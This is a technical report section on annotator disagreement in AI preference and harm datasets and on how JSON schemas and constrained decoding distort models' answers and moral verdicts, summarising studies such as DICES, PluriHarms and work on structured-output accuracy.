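Developers often combine several annotators' labels for an item into one label, which acts as a second response format. Suppose five annotators each say whether a prompt is harmful. Their answers can form 32 patterns, which carry up to 5 bits. Counting only the yeses leaves six possible totals, or at most 2.58 bits. Taking the majority leaves two possible labels, or at most 1 bit, because a 3–2 vote and a 5–0 vote both become "harmful".

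The majority view among five annotators is also an unreliable estimate of what most people think. If 60% of a population would call the prompt harmful, five people picked at random will produce a "not harmful" majority about 32% of the time.

### What the alternatives keep

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) describes several ways to preserve more of the disagreement among annotators. A *soft label* records the share of annotators who gave each answer, such as 60% harmful and 40% not, and a model trained on it learns to predict the split instead of the majority answer. Soft labels distinguish a 3–2 vote from a 5–0 vote, but they don't show who dissented. If annotators split 3–2 on two prompts, the same two people may have dissented both times because of a shared conviction, or four different people may have dissented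 for unrelated reasons.

Keeping each annotator's labels separate preserves that pattern. Researchers can then train a model to predict the answers of each person, or of groups of similar people. Röttger and colleagues cite work on abuse detection in which such models predicted even a single combined label better than ordinary models did. In *jury learning*, a developer explicitly chooses whose judgement counts by setting the make-up of an imaginary jury, and the system predicts how its members would judge a piece of content. The verdicts are still predictions, and are likely to be least reliable for groups with few annotators in the data.

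### Causes of disagreement in preference data

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined why people disagree about pairs of AI replies. The researchers obtained the individual labels behind two datasets that had been released with only combined labels. In MultiPref, four people compared each of about 10,000 pairs. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored each reply from 1 to 5, and the researchers treated the gap between a person's two scores as a preference. They counted a pair as disputed if people preferred different replies, unless all the preferences were slight. By this definition, 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs were disputed. The original release of HelpSteer2 had left out samples with high disagreement.

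Three of the researchers then read 50 disputed pairs from each dataset and noted the likely causes, often more than one per pair.

| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Layout, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in a reply | 14% | 24% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
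| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| One reply refuses and the other complies | 5% | 4% |
| Limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |

Errors played a part in at most a quarter of the disputes, so the minority answer was usually not a mistake. However, this estimate relies on the researchers' own readings of the pairs, which can't show whether the annotators would have given the same answers a week later.

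Most of the disputes also have little to do with moral values. Someone who prefers a 53-word reply about gold and silver necklaces to a 356-word one wants a shorter answer, which a product could provide with a length setting. In another MultiPref pair, one reply says that physically disciplining a pet is never acceptable, and the other lists acceptable ways to do it. A majority label on this second pair teaches a model which moral position to take, but in the training data it looks the same as a majority label about length.

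Keeping every label doesn't solve the problem if the reward model still gives each reply one score. Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry reward models on majority labels and on all the individual labels, then tested whether a small gap between two replies' scores indicated that annotators disagreed about them. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a random disputed pair as more contentious than a random agreed one. On MultiPref, the model trained on majority labels got 0.458 and the one trained on every label got 0.438, both worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Disputed pairs may often differ in conspicuous ways, such as length, that push the replies' scores apart.

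Their alternative adapts the approach of Siththaranjan and colleagues, described earlier, and predicts an average score, μ, and a spread, σ, for each reply. The gap between two replies then varies from person to person:

$$r_A - r_B \sim N\big(\mu_A - \mu_B,\ \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B\big).$$

*N* is a normal distribution with the given average and variance, and ρ accounts for people's tendency to judge similar replies alike. A gap smaller than 0.5 in either direction counts as a tie, and a gap of at least 1.5 as a strong preference. Suppose the average gap is zero. If the standard deviation is 0.5, 68% of people see a tie and almost nobody has a strong preference. If it is 2, only 20% see a tie, 23% strongly prefer *A*, and 23% strongly prefer *B*. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model would give the replies equal scores in both cases.

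This model reached an AUROC of 0.615 on MultiPref and was as good as the others at predicting which reply people preferred. A version that predicted the full distribution of 1-to-5 scores reached 0.648 on HelpSteer2. Both are improvements, but even the better one ranks about a third of such comparisons wrongly.

Language models used as judges have a similar weakness. One judge named a winner in 73.8% of the disputed MultiPref pairs, about as often as in the pairs people agreed on (73.1%). Zhang and colleagues also examined the 50 prompts that their model rated most divisive in the WildBench benchmark. In 21 of them, some models complied while others refused, and the benchmark's judge preferred the complying reply every time. Models that asked the user to clarify an ambiguous request lost in five of six cases. The researchers suggest removing divisive prompts from tests of general ability.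 This would be fairer to cautious models, but it would also remove many of the questions on which models' values differ, so developers would need to test those separately.

### Safety and harm ratings

To see whether disagreement follows social groups, researchers need many people to rate the same items. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, had 123 people in the US rate 350 conversations in which testers tried to provoke a chatbot, and kept 104 raters after quality checks. They recruited for a balance of age, gender and racial groups. Each person answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and other concerns, and a single "yes" made the conversation unsafe in that person's overall verdict. A rater with one mild worry about political content was thus recorded with the same verdict as one who saw a serious threat. The majority verdict differed from a safety expert's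 label for 34% of the conversations. In most of these cases (30% of all conversations), the expert called the conversation unsafe and the majority called it safe.

*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes an exchange in which a tester proposed looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promised to be there when the tester got back. Of the 104 raters, 61 called this unsafe, 35 called it safe and the rest were unsure. Among the 23 Black raters, 70% called it unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. The majority label would have depended on which of these groups a developer recruited.

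Few differences between groups were this simple. Across the full dataset of 1,340 conversations, Homan and colleagues found that race mattered mainly in combination with other factors, such as gender or how harmful the conversation was. Indigenous and South Asian raters were particularly sensitive to the degree of harm, although only ten raters identified as Indigenous. The team identified unreliable raters partly by looking for people who disagreed with everyone else unusually often. They checked these raters by hand before removing anyone, but this kind of filter can still remove sincere dissenters. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that separating sincere differences from errors and badly designed questions needs more work.

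Group membership is also a poor guide to any one person's answers. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) had 100 people in the US rate the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. The team generated versions of many requests, from benign to clearly harmful, and chose most of the prompts from the middle of that range, so the results don't show how often people disagree about ordinary prompts. Features of the prompt, such as whether it involved harm to children, explained 27% of the variation in ratings. Annotators' demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3%, or 6.9% when combinations of traits were included. The prompts varied so much that traits could never have explained a large share.

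GPT-4.1 predicted a person's ratings more accurately from their own earlier ratings than from the group's averages. With 100 of someone's ratings, its predictions of the other 50 were off by 19.6 points on average, compared with 25.4 points with the group's averages. GPT-5's results were similar. People's ratings must therefore contain something stable and personal, though part of it may be a habit of giving high or low numbers.

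Li and colleagues also replaced a person's ratings with a written summary of the values behind them, which raised GPT-4.1's error to 23.3 points. WildGuard, a safety filter, was off by 40.3 points when it gave only a safe or unsafe verdict and by 36.4 when it gave a probability, so some of its error came from the two-way format.

### Instructions that invite or discourage disagreement

The amount of disagreement in a dataset also depends on whether the instructions allow it. Röttger and colleagues distinguish *descriptive* annotation, which invites annotators' own judgement, from *prescriptive* annotation, which tells them to apply one standard. They randomly divided 60 people into three groups of 20, who all labelled the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. The first group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The second group received detailed guidelines and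 had to say whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. The third group answered the same question as the second but received only a short definition.

Pairs of annotators in the first group agreed 73.9% of the time on average, but chance alone would produce about 67% agreement. Fleiss' kappa, like Krippendorff's alpha, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The first group scored 0.20, the second 0.78 and the third 0.15. Detailed guidelines produced the second group's high agreement, while asking about "criteria" with a short definition did not improve agreement. A developer who gives labellers a brief definition and treats the results as company policy is probably collecting personal opinions.

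The second group's agreement shows that people could follow the guidelines, but they may not have believed in them. Someone who saw only the labels would think the same tweets were uncontroversial in one dataset and contested in the other. Röttger and colleagues think either approach can be right, depending on the purpose. Firm instructions suit content moderation, for example, but not polling. If a company publishes its written rules, outsiders can also criticise them. Röttger and colleagues object to datasets whose creators didn't deliberately choose either approach, because nobody can then tell whether annotators disagreed because they held different beliefs or because some failed to apply the rule.

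### Disagreement without a settled view

Descriptive annotation assumes that people have views to describe. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some of the disagreement that researchers want to preserve doesn't reflect values, because it comes from non-attitudes, answers people give without holding a real view. To find these, they looked at how often the same person gave conflicting answers.

They used a small language model to convert each prompt into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, and compared these lists to find similar prompts rated by the same person. In PRISM, where people rated replies with a slider, 136 of 683 similar pairs (20%), including the greeting described earlier, received scores at least 15 points apart. In PluriHarms, 240 of 673 pairs (36%) did. One person in PluriHarms rated the harm of a request for ways to override a reactor's controls while ignoring alarms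 at 100, and that of a reworded request for much the same thing at 0.

Two items with similar embeddings may deserve different scores. Both the prompt and the reply were identical in only 65 of the 136 PRISM cases. The researchers classified only the 44 described earlier, in which the same model had also written both replies. The PluriHarms comparisons all come from seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues judged that four of the pairs differed in ways that should affect the rating. In one of these, the first prompt is a question about how a school records grades, and the second is about what personal details it keeps about its pupils. People rated the second 22.7 points more harmful on average, which seems reasonable. But even for the three pairs the researchers considered equivalent, 29% of people's ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30, which is a lot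 of inconsistency for anyone training a model on single ratings.

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the more inconsistent PluriHarms annotators flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half also rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average. If inconsistency were only random error, the two halves should have had similar averages.

The 18.6% figure is hard to interpret. The paper's appendix describes a simulation with five annotators per prompt. When all five came from the consistent half, 17 of the 150 labels (11%) flipped. Another 11 flipped when all five came from the inconsistent half. The 18.6% figure may combine these two counts, which together come to almost 19%. Removing half the annotators at random would also flip some borderline labels.

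"Inconsistent" also has a different meaning in this part of the study. The researchers sorted prompts into themes, such as privacy, and divided the variance of a person's ratings within a theme by the variance expected in random sets of that person's ratings. A high ratio counts as inconsistent. But PluriHarms deliberately contains mild and severe prompts, often on the same theme. Someone who rates a mild privacy prompt 10 and a severe one 90 is making a sensible distinction, yet this raises the ratio, while rating every privacy prompt 80 lowers it. Some of the "inconsistent" half may have been more discerning, which could also explain why they saw less harm overall.

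The study also does not show any effect on a trained reward model. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is an open question whether filtering or reweighting annotators would improve one.

The most serious objection they discuss is that better statistical models could treat all this as noise, for instance by estimating how reliable each annotator is. They reply that one noise term can't handle both non-attitudes, which give no information about a person's values, and preferences constructed on the spot, which give some. They add that errors leaning towards leniency won't cancel out, though this reply depends on the disputed measure of inconsistency. Another objection is that people weren't paying attention. They reply that inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks, and that it varies with the wording and the type of content.

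They estimate that repeating 5% of the items in a $5,000 labelling job would add $250 to the cost, but they don't know how much checking is needed to improve the data. They accept that the problem may be rarer or less harmful in practice than their examples suggest.

These results are compatible with the evidence that people's ratings are partly predictable. A person can tend to see harm in certain requests but do so inconsistently from one prompt to the next.

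### When to average, model or count

How a developer should handle disagreement depends on why it consulted annotators. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* explains what the roles of extension, evidence and authority imply for combining labels. The table applies this reasoning to a 3–2 split, using the paper's examples.

| Role of the annotators | Example | What to do with a 3–2 split |
|---|---|---|
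| Extend the designers' judgement | Should the model sound excited or neutral? | Take the majority, or let the designers overrule it |
| Give evidence about a fact | Is this medication dose correct? | Take the majority, if the annotators are competent |
| Give evidence about a community's views | Is it offensive to repeat these song lyrics? | Keep the split as 60–40 |
| Hold authority | Should the model take a side in a political controversy? | Count the votes under a fair rule |

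OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT project is a clear case of extension. The researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they marked down applicants for labelling work who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. When the goal is to match the researchers' preferences, it makes sense to treat disagreement among annotators as error and average it out.

For factual questions, the case for majorities comes from Condorcet's jury theorem. If each annotator is right with probability *q*, independently of the others, a majority of five is right with probability

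$$\sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k} q^k (1-q)^{5-k}.$$

The majority is right 84% of the time when *q* is 0.7, but only 32% when *q* is 0.4. Taking the majority verdict therefore reduces accuracy when most people lack the relevant knowledge, and it helps much less when people share the same blind spot. Harm may be such a case. The paper notes that people in a particular social position can often foresee harms that outsiders miss, so a developer gathering evidence about harm needs varied annotators more than a proportional sample. In the lynching exchange, the Black raters' verdicts may be better evidence than the overall majority's.

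When researchers want to know what a community thinks, disagreement among annotators is itself the finding, so checking annotators against an expert's answers or against each other would be a mistake. Modeling annotators individually can help when views differ between groups, but only if the annotators represent the community.

A group of annotators has authority only if it is random or representative and the developer is willing to accept the result. The paper calls such a group a "mini-legislature". Majority rule is a familiar way to settle its disagreements, and people can accept losing one vote if they have a fair chance of winning others. A minority that loses every time has a stronger complaint, and the paper leaves open whether its votes should count for more. The paper advises developers to separate questions about tone, facts and political judgement, which one set of labels often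 mixes, and to use a different process for each.

The DICES experts and the crowd can both be right, depending on the raters' role. The expert's label should prevail if the raters' job was to apply the company's safety policy, and the majority's verdict should prevail if it was to represent the public.

The same distinction affects whether a developer should remove inconsistent annotators. An annotator who contradicts an earlier answer provides weaker evidence, so it makes sense to give that person's labels less weight. Giving less weight to people who hold authority is much harder to justify. Voters don't have to pass a consistency test. Removing the less consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators would also have removed the more lenient half.

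## Output schemas and constrained decoding

When a language model answers through a schema, it has only the options that the developer built in, whereas an annotator who finds that no option fits can skip the item, write to the researchers or click something at random. *Constrained decoding* enforces the schema as the model writes by blocking every token that would break the required format.

### From schema to mask

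A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step, it scores every token in its vocabulary. The software turns those scores into probabilities and picks a token. Constrained decoding removes some tokens before the software picks one.

A schema with a single field, "verdict", whose only values are "wrong" and "acceptable" permits two outputs, apart from differences in spacing: `{"verdict": "wrong"}` and `{"verdict": "acceptable"}`. The software translates the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that generates exactly the permitted texts, and compiles the grammar into an automaton, an abstract machine whose state records how far the text has got. In *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, Dang, Song and colleagues (2026) built their automaton from small parts, joining single strings and numbers into lists,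 objects and whole schemas. If objects can be nested to any depth, the automaton also needs a stack to keep track of open brackets. *Attention Meets Reachability* (Alpay and Senturk, 2026) works out the theory of automata with a stack.

Before each token, the software finds the tokens that would leave at least one way to finish the text correctly. At the very start, only tokens that begin with the opening brace pass this test. Once the text reaches the value of "verdict", the software allows "wrong", "acceptable" and any fragment that starts one of them, such as "acc". It sets every other token's score to minus infinity, which makes its probability zero, and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1:

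$$q(v) = \frac{e^{s_v}}{\sum_{w \in A} e^{s_w}} \quad \text{for } v \text{ in } A.$$

Here *v* is a token, *s* with a subscript is a token's score and *A* is the set of allowed tokens. The software picks a token using these new probabilities, updates the automaton and repeats the process for the next token. It lets the model stop only when the text is complete.

In this example the schema fixes almost all of the output, including the braces, quotation marks and field name, so the whole moral judgement depends on the probabilities at one or two tokens. Alpay and Senturk also prove that two grammars which permit the same texts produce the same mask at every step. So if the right answer is missing from the list, the developer has to add it, because rewriting the rules without permitting new texts won't change the mask.

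OpenAI also describes an older setting, JSON mode, which ensures that the output is valid JSON but not that it fits the schema. A model in that mode could still write "it depends" in the verdict field.

### How a mask changes a moral verdict

Suppose a developer asks a model whether the man in the earlier example should tell the widow about her late husband's affair, and the candidates for the model's next word have these probabilities.

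| Answer | Before the mask | After the mask |
|---|---|---|
| It depends | 0.70 | 0 |
| Wrong | 0.18 | 0.60 |
| Acceptable | 0.12 | 0.40 |

The two permitted answers had a total probability of 0.30, so the software divides each answer's probability by 0.30. "Wrong" is still one and a half times as likely as "acceptable", but the new probabilities no longer show that both were minority answers. If the software picks at random according to the new probabilities, 60% of the recorded verdicts will be "wrong". Developers who want repeatable results often take the most likely token instead, which makes every recorded verdict "wrong", although the model gave that answer a probability of only 0.18.

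If the schema excludes "it depends", asking many times doesn't reveal how likely the model was to choose it. A model that never says "it depends" and splits 60–40 between "wrong" and "acceptable" would produce the same data as one that gives "it depends" a probability of 0.97, "wrong" 0.018 and "acceptable" 0.012.

The total probability of the permitted answers before rescaling distinguishes these models. It is 0.30 for the first, 1 for the second and 0.03 for the third. The software has to compute this total anyway, so a developer who runs the model could record it. A low total is a reason to recheck the options, but it doesn't prove that the model had a different view, because the model might have been about to write "Wrong" with a capital letter, or "It would be wrong".

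The example also leaves out that developers usually tell the model which answers the field accepts. A model that reads this may drop "it depends" before the mask has any effect. The recorded total would then be close to 1 and look normal, even though the conditional view had been lost because of the request rather than the mask.

### Distorted probabilities among the permitted answers

In the table, each answer starts with a different word, and the model always finishes the word it starts. Rescaling once therefore gives exactly the model's own probabilities among the permitted answers. The probabilities of longer answers can be distorted in another way, because the mask allows any token that *can* lead to a valid output, however unlikely the model is to complete one from there.

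Dang and colleagues illustrate this with a model that writes three digits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The constraint requires exactly one 1, which leaves 001, 010 and 100. The model was equally likely to write any of them, so each should have a probability of 1/3. But the mask allows either digit at the first step, so half of all outputs begin with 1. These must continue with 00, so 100 has a probability of 1/2. The other two strings have a probability of 1/4 each.

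In general, if *p*(*x*) is the model's probability of writing a complete valid output *x*, then the true distribution over valid outputs and the one that masking produces are

$$p(x \mid C) = \frac{p(x)}{p(C)} \qquad \text{and} \qquad q(x) = \frac{p(x)}{Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_n}.$$

*C* is the constraint, and *p*(*C*) is the total probability of all valid outputs. *Z* with a subscript is the share of probability that the mask leaves at that step. The true distribution divides the probability of every valid output by *p*(*C*), here 3/8, which turns 1/8 into 1/3. Masking instead divides by a number that depends on the output, and it inflates an output more when it removes more probability on the way there. On the way to 100, the mask removes half the probability twice, so 1/8 becomes 1/2. On the way to 001 or 010, it removes half only once, so 1/8 becomes 1/4.

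Constrained decoding can reverse a moral verdict. Imagine a field that accepts only "wrong" and "not wrong", and a model that starts with "wrong" 30% of the time and "not" 70% of the time. After "not", the model nearly always continues with "clear", as in "not clear without knowing more", and writes "wrong" only 10% of the time. Without constraints, it therefore produces "wrong" in 30% of cases and "not wrong" in 7%, so about 81% of its valid outputs are "wrong" and 19% are "not wrong". Constrained decoding allows "not" at the first step, because it could lead to a valid answer, but then blocks "clear" and forces the model to write "wrong". As a result, the developer's records show "not wrong" 70% of the time. Something similar could happen with "acceptable" and "unacceptable" if the model's vocabulary splits off "un", because "unclear" starts the same way.

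An exact correction would, at each step, multiply every allowed token's probability by the chance that the model, after writing that token, would finish with a valid output without the constraint. For "wrong" that gives 0.30 × 1, and for "not" it gives 0.70 × 0.1, which restores the 81–19 split. Nobody can compute the chance of a valid finish exactly for a realistic grammar, because that requires summing over every possible continuation.

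The simplest solution is *rejection sampling*, in which the model writes freely and the software discards outputs until one is valid. This gives the true distribution, but with a complicated schema a valid output may almost never appear. *Sequential Monte Carlo* generates several drafts in parallel, gives more weight to those that masking has under-represented, and periodically replaces low-weight drafts with copies of high-weight ones. It approaches the true distribution as the number of drafts grows.

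Better lookahead reduces the number of drafts needed. Dang and colleagues trained a small, simple statistical model to imitate the language model, then used the small model to estimate each token's chance of leading to a valid finish. With 16 drafts, this raised accuracy on a test of calling software functions in JSON from 69.7% to 71.6%, but made writing 3 to 10 times slower than with no constraint. A faster version, which only checks whether the output can still finish within the length limit, added about 10% to the writing time and made every output valid. Ordinary masking with four drafts left almost 5% of outputs invalid, partly because a model can run out of room while its text is still valid but unfinished.

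Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, learn the correction instead, from 1,000 unconstrained outputs per grammar. Their program uses the automaton's state and the candidate token to predict whether the output will be valid. On formulas for a logic benchmark, it brought the output four to five times closer to the true distribution than masking did, at close to the same speed, but plain masking was closer to that distribution on one of their database queries. A method that learns while it samples took about 84 minutes to produce a single query under their full database grammar.

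None of this work tested moral labels. A developer with a short list of verdicts can mostly avoid the distortion by choosing labels that don't start the same way as another likely answer. The corrections also can't restore an answer that the schema excludes. In the widow's case, rejection sampling would discard seven answers in ten and still produce a 60–40 split, though someone could read the discarded answers.

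### Requests for JSON and the variety of answers

Merely asking a model for JSON may also change its answers. Parikh (2026), in *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, tested this with 31 prompts that have many equally good answers. Thirty had the form "Name a tree" or "Name a color", and the last was "Pick a word". Each of the 44 models answered every prompt four times in ordinary chat, with a request for one word only, and four times with a request for JSON containing a single field for the word. No software enforced the JSON format in this part of the study.

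Parikh scored each answer by its *surprisal*, which measures how unlikely it is given the other 43 models' answers. An answer that matches half of the others has a surprisal of about 1 bit, and one that matches a sixteenth has about 4 bits. Average surprisal was 1.80 bits in chat and 1.58 in JSON. This is roughly equivalent to a typical answer matching 29% of the other models' answers in chat and 33% in JSON. The change is modest but far larger than chance would explain.

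The clearest single case was "Pick a word". The share of answers that were "serendipity" rose from 41% in chat to 64% in JSON, and the number of different words fell from 52 to 36.

JSON mostly strengthened existing favourites. The most common answer stayed the same in 28 of the 31 categories. In the other three, the chat favourite had been weak; butterflies replaced ants, for example. The models with the most unusual answers changed most. DeepSeek-V3.2 fell from 2.63 bits to 1.32, while models that already gave common answers hardly changed. Only six models showed individually significant changes, and all six became more conventional.

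To test whether providers reduce the randomness of sampling when a request asks for JSON, Parikh checked how often each model repeated itself. The number of different answers per sample fell from 0.42 to 0.39, too small a drop to explain the result. The models were picking different answers than before, with nearly as much variation.

Some answers changed completely between chat and JSON. Parikh found 144 cases in which a model repeatedly gave an answer other than the most popular one, and sampled each case 20 times in each format. JSON significantly changed the answers in 76 of these cases, usually towards the popular choice. But it could also lead a model to consistently give a new answer. Asked for a colour, Claude Fable 5 never said cerulean in chat but said it every time in JSON. Asked for a fruit, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra both said mango in all 20 chats. In JSON, Fable 5 said mango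 in 19 of 20 answers, while Terra said apple in all 20.

XML, which also uses labelled fields, had about the same effect as JSON. YAML and CSV did not reduce surprisal significantly across the 31 prompts, and an instruction to put the answer in square brackets slightly increased it. Parikh attributes the effect of JSON and XML to developers training models to answer in these formats when using software tools, which favours conventional answers. This probably isn't the full explanation, because "serendipity" also became more common under YAML and CSV. Parikh used a single wording for each format, so the wording could have caused part of the effect.

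Enforcing the schema lowered average surprisal only slightly more than requesting JSON did. For the 36 models whose providers supported enforcement, the average was 1.79 bits in chat, 1.56 with a request for JSON and 1.53 with the schema enforced. But these questions invite any suitable word, so enforcement constrained only the JSON structure around the answer. The result doesn't show that enforcement makes equally little difference when a field permits only two verdicts.

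The prompts were about things like words, colours and trees, so extending these results to values is an inference. If the inference holds, models' moral views will look more alike to researchers who survey them through JSON than to users in chat, and models with unusual views will seem to lose them. Parikh expects this problem in surveys of models and in automated judging. But the inference may not hold, because a model may have strong reasons for a moral verdict that a change of format wouldn't disturb, whereas a slight pull towards the familiar can settle a choice between oak and hornbeam, where there is little reason to prefer either. Asking models the same moral questions in chat and in JSON, with no limit on the answer in either, would be a simple way to find out.

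### The dispute over lost accuracy

Researchers have disagreed since at least 2024 about whether structured output makes answers worse, which is a separate question from whether it makes them more alike. In four works from 2026, researchers tried to separate the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it, and they reached conflicting conclusions.

In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) found that asking a model for a format lowered accuracy more than enforcing the format did. They tested ten models on mathematics, science and logic problems and some writing tasks, using JSON and three other formats. For the six models with public weights, asking for a format lowered accuracy on the problems by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 1.6. In 36 of the 39 comparisons with a significant effect, the effect was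 present before any enforcement.

Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, reached the opposite conclusion from 200 school mathematics problems. Asking for JSON slightly improved the accuracy of two of three models. Enforcing it then lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy by only 1.2 points but Llama-3.1-8B's by 25.3, from 80.5% to 55.2%. Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, also found that enforcement reduced accuracy in models small enough to run on a phone, from 19.7% when the prompt asked for JSON to 11.0% when the software enforced a schema.

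Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, agree with Lee and colleagues that the prompt is important. When they kept the prompt and the expected format the same, enforced output was as good as or better than unenforced output. The most consistent gains, of up to 17.4%, came from schemas that also ruled out impossible answers, for example by requiring exactly four letters in a puzzle whose solution has four.

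| Study | Models | Effect of asking for the format | Further effect of enforcing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Six open-weight models, 3 to 32 billion parameters | 3.9-point loss on average | 1.6-point loss on average |
| Verma | Three open-weight models, 8 to 20 billion | From a 5.7-point gain to a 3.4-point loss | 1.2- to 25.3-point loss |
| Ray | Three open-weight models, under 2 billion | Not reported | 8.7-point loss, or 1.0 if unusable answers count as wrong |
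| Nguyen and colleagues | Open-weight models, 1.7 to 32 billion | Not measured separately | Usually a gain |

The disagreement is partly about what counts as a correct answer. Ray's 19.7% includes correct answers inside broken JSON that no program could read. If those count as wrong, the comparison is 12.0% against 11.0%, and the loss nearly disappears. Nguyen and colleagues count unreadable answers as wrong, which favours enforcement. Counting them as wrong makes sense for a company that needs working software, but not for someone who wants to know what a model would conclude.

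Schemas also differ in how much room they leave for reasoning. Lee and colleagues' formats included a section for reasoning before the answer, and Nguyen and colleagues let models reason either in a field or before the formatted part. Ray's main schema accepted only an answer, which could explain why Ray found more harm. Reason fields come up again later as a remedy.

The loss also depends on the model. Verma found a loss twenty times as large for one model as for another on the same task and schema. SmolLM2, one of Ray's three models, did better with enforcement because it was so bad at writing JSON without it. In Lee and colleagues' tests, three newer commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, lost little or nothing when the prompt asked for a format. None of these studies tested the strongest current models, but the trend suggests that those models lose less.

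The serving software, which runs the model and applies the mask, is the least visible factor. SmolLM2's accuracy changed when Ray moved it from one widely used serving program to another. GPT-5.4 nano performed well with enforced JSON, but its accuracy on mathematics fell by 59 points with enforced XML. It filled the answer field with phrases such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints", which fit the format but did not answer the problems.

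Ray's most striking result may also come from the software. A small model turned meeting requests into calendar entries, and 91.5% of the entries were correct when the prompt asked for JSON, compared with 48.0% when the software enforced the schema. Nearly all the errors were in the meeting's length. In one case, a request for 30 minutes became an entry for 180. Blocking schema violations can't explain the loss, because all 200 entries had already fitted the schema without enforcement, and a mask can change an output only by blocking a token the model would otherwise have written. Perhaps the software was stricter than the schema about something like spacing, or the scoring had ignored extra text around the JSON.

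Nguyen and colleagues support the claim that enforcement is harmless with a proof based on the formula for *q*(*x*) given earlier. Each *Z* is at most 1, so dividing by it can't lower the probability of a permitted answer. If the prompt and the reasoning so far are the same, and the correct answer is permitted, masking therefore can't make that answer less likely. They acknowledge that the assumption fails when a constraint excludes the correct answer. The proof covers a mathematics problem whose answer field accepts any text, but not a moral question whose answer field accepts only two words. In the widow's case, if "it depends" is the best answer, the mask lowers its probability from 0.70 to zero.

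Average accuracy also doesn't show how many answers a format changes. Lee and colleagues found that, of the questions a model had answered correctly in free text, it got 24.1% wrong when a format was requested and 25.9% wrong when one was enforced. Since average accuracy fell by only a few points, many other answers must have gone from wrong to right. Some answers would have changed anyway if the researchers had asked twice in the same format. Changes were most common where the format made the output much shorter or much longer than it would have been, which suggests that how much working the model writes out matters. The researchers could tell which changes were for the worse because mathematics questions have known answers, whereas with moral verdicts, which this report discusses later under different prompts, they could tell only that the answer had changed.

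Lee and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy by letting the model answer freely and then asking it to reformat the answer. If the format for a moral question lacks an option the model needs, this moves the problem to the second step. The free answer would include the condition, which is useful if someone saves that answer, but the model would still have to turn "it depends" into one of the two permitted words.

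### Field descriptions as instructions

A schema can also contain a written description of each field. When software passes the schema to a model, the model receives these descriptions, though programmers tend to regard them as notes for other programmers. Lin (2026), in *Your Prompt Is Not the Only Prompt*, tested how much they matter. The task was to sort 48 short workplace messages by the structure of their argument, such as a conclusion followed by a reason. The four categories had invented names such as "tomil" and "varek", so a model could do well only by using the definitions, and Lin could vary where those appeared.

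Most models did about equally well whether the definitions were in the schema or in the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions to the model. But GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 did 11 to 13 points better with the definitions in the system prompt. When GPT-5.4 reasoned first, it made no mistakes with the definitions in either place.

Lin then put the correct definitions in the system prompt and swapped the definitions in the schema, so that each category had another category's description. If models ignored the schema's descriptions, the swap would have made no difference.

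| Model, without extra reasoning | Correct definitions in the system prompt only | Conflicting definitions added in the schema |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 91.3% | 93.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.6% | 86.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 93.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 73.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52.5% | 7.1% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 7.1%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, so it must often have been following the swapped definitions rather than merely being confused. GPT-5.5 made no mistakes without the conflict but got about a quarter of the messages wrong with it, so greater ability doesn't guarantee that a model will follow the system prompt. The test used one small task, so the exact percentages shouldn't be taken too seriously, but the differences between models are much too large to be due to chance.

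A schema used for value judgements may contain a second moral standard that nobody intended. Suppose a company's system prompt defines conduct as unacceptable only if it harms someone, but the verdict field still has an old description that reads "unacceptable if most people would disapprove". Different models would give different verdicts on harmless but unpopular behaviour, depending on which text influenced them more. A reviewer who checked only the prompt would miss the conflict. Lin recommends putting definitions in the system prompt by default and, above all, keeping them in one place so that two versions can't diverge.

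A field's description can also widen what the field records. Lin quotes one from OpenAI's examples: "Type of violation, if the content is violating guidelines. Null otherwise." The second sentence is an instruction to return null when there is no violation to report.

### Refusals and schemas with nowhere to put them

OpenAI returns refusals separately from the schema's fields, and its *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* explains that a developer's program can detect them automatically. OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many companies' models, documents one of OpenAI's formats in *OpenAIResponsesRefusalContent*. In that format, a refusal is a separate type of content, labelled "refusal", with the model's explanation as its text. A program that reads the answers should check for a refusal first, then check that the output wasn't cut off, and only then read the verdict.

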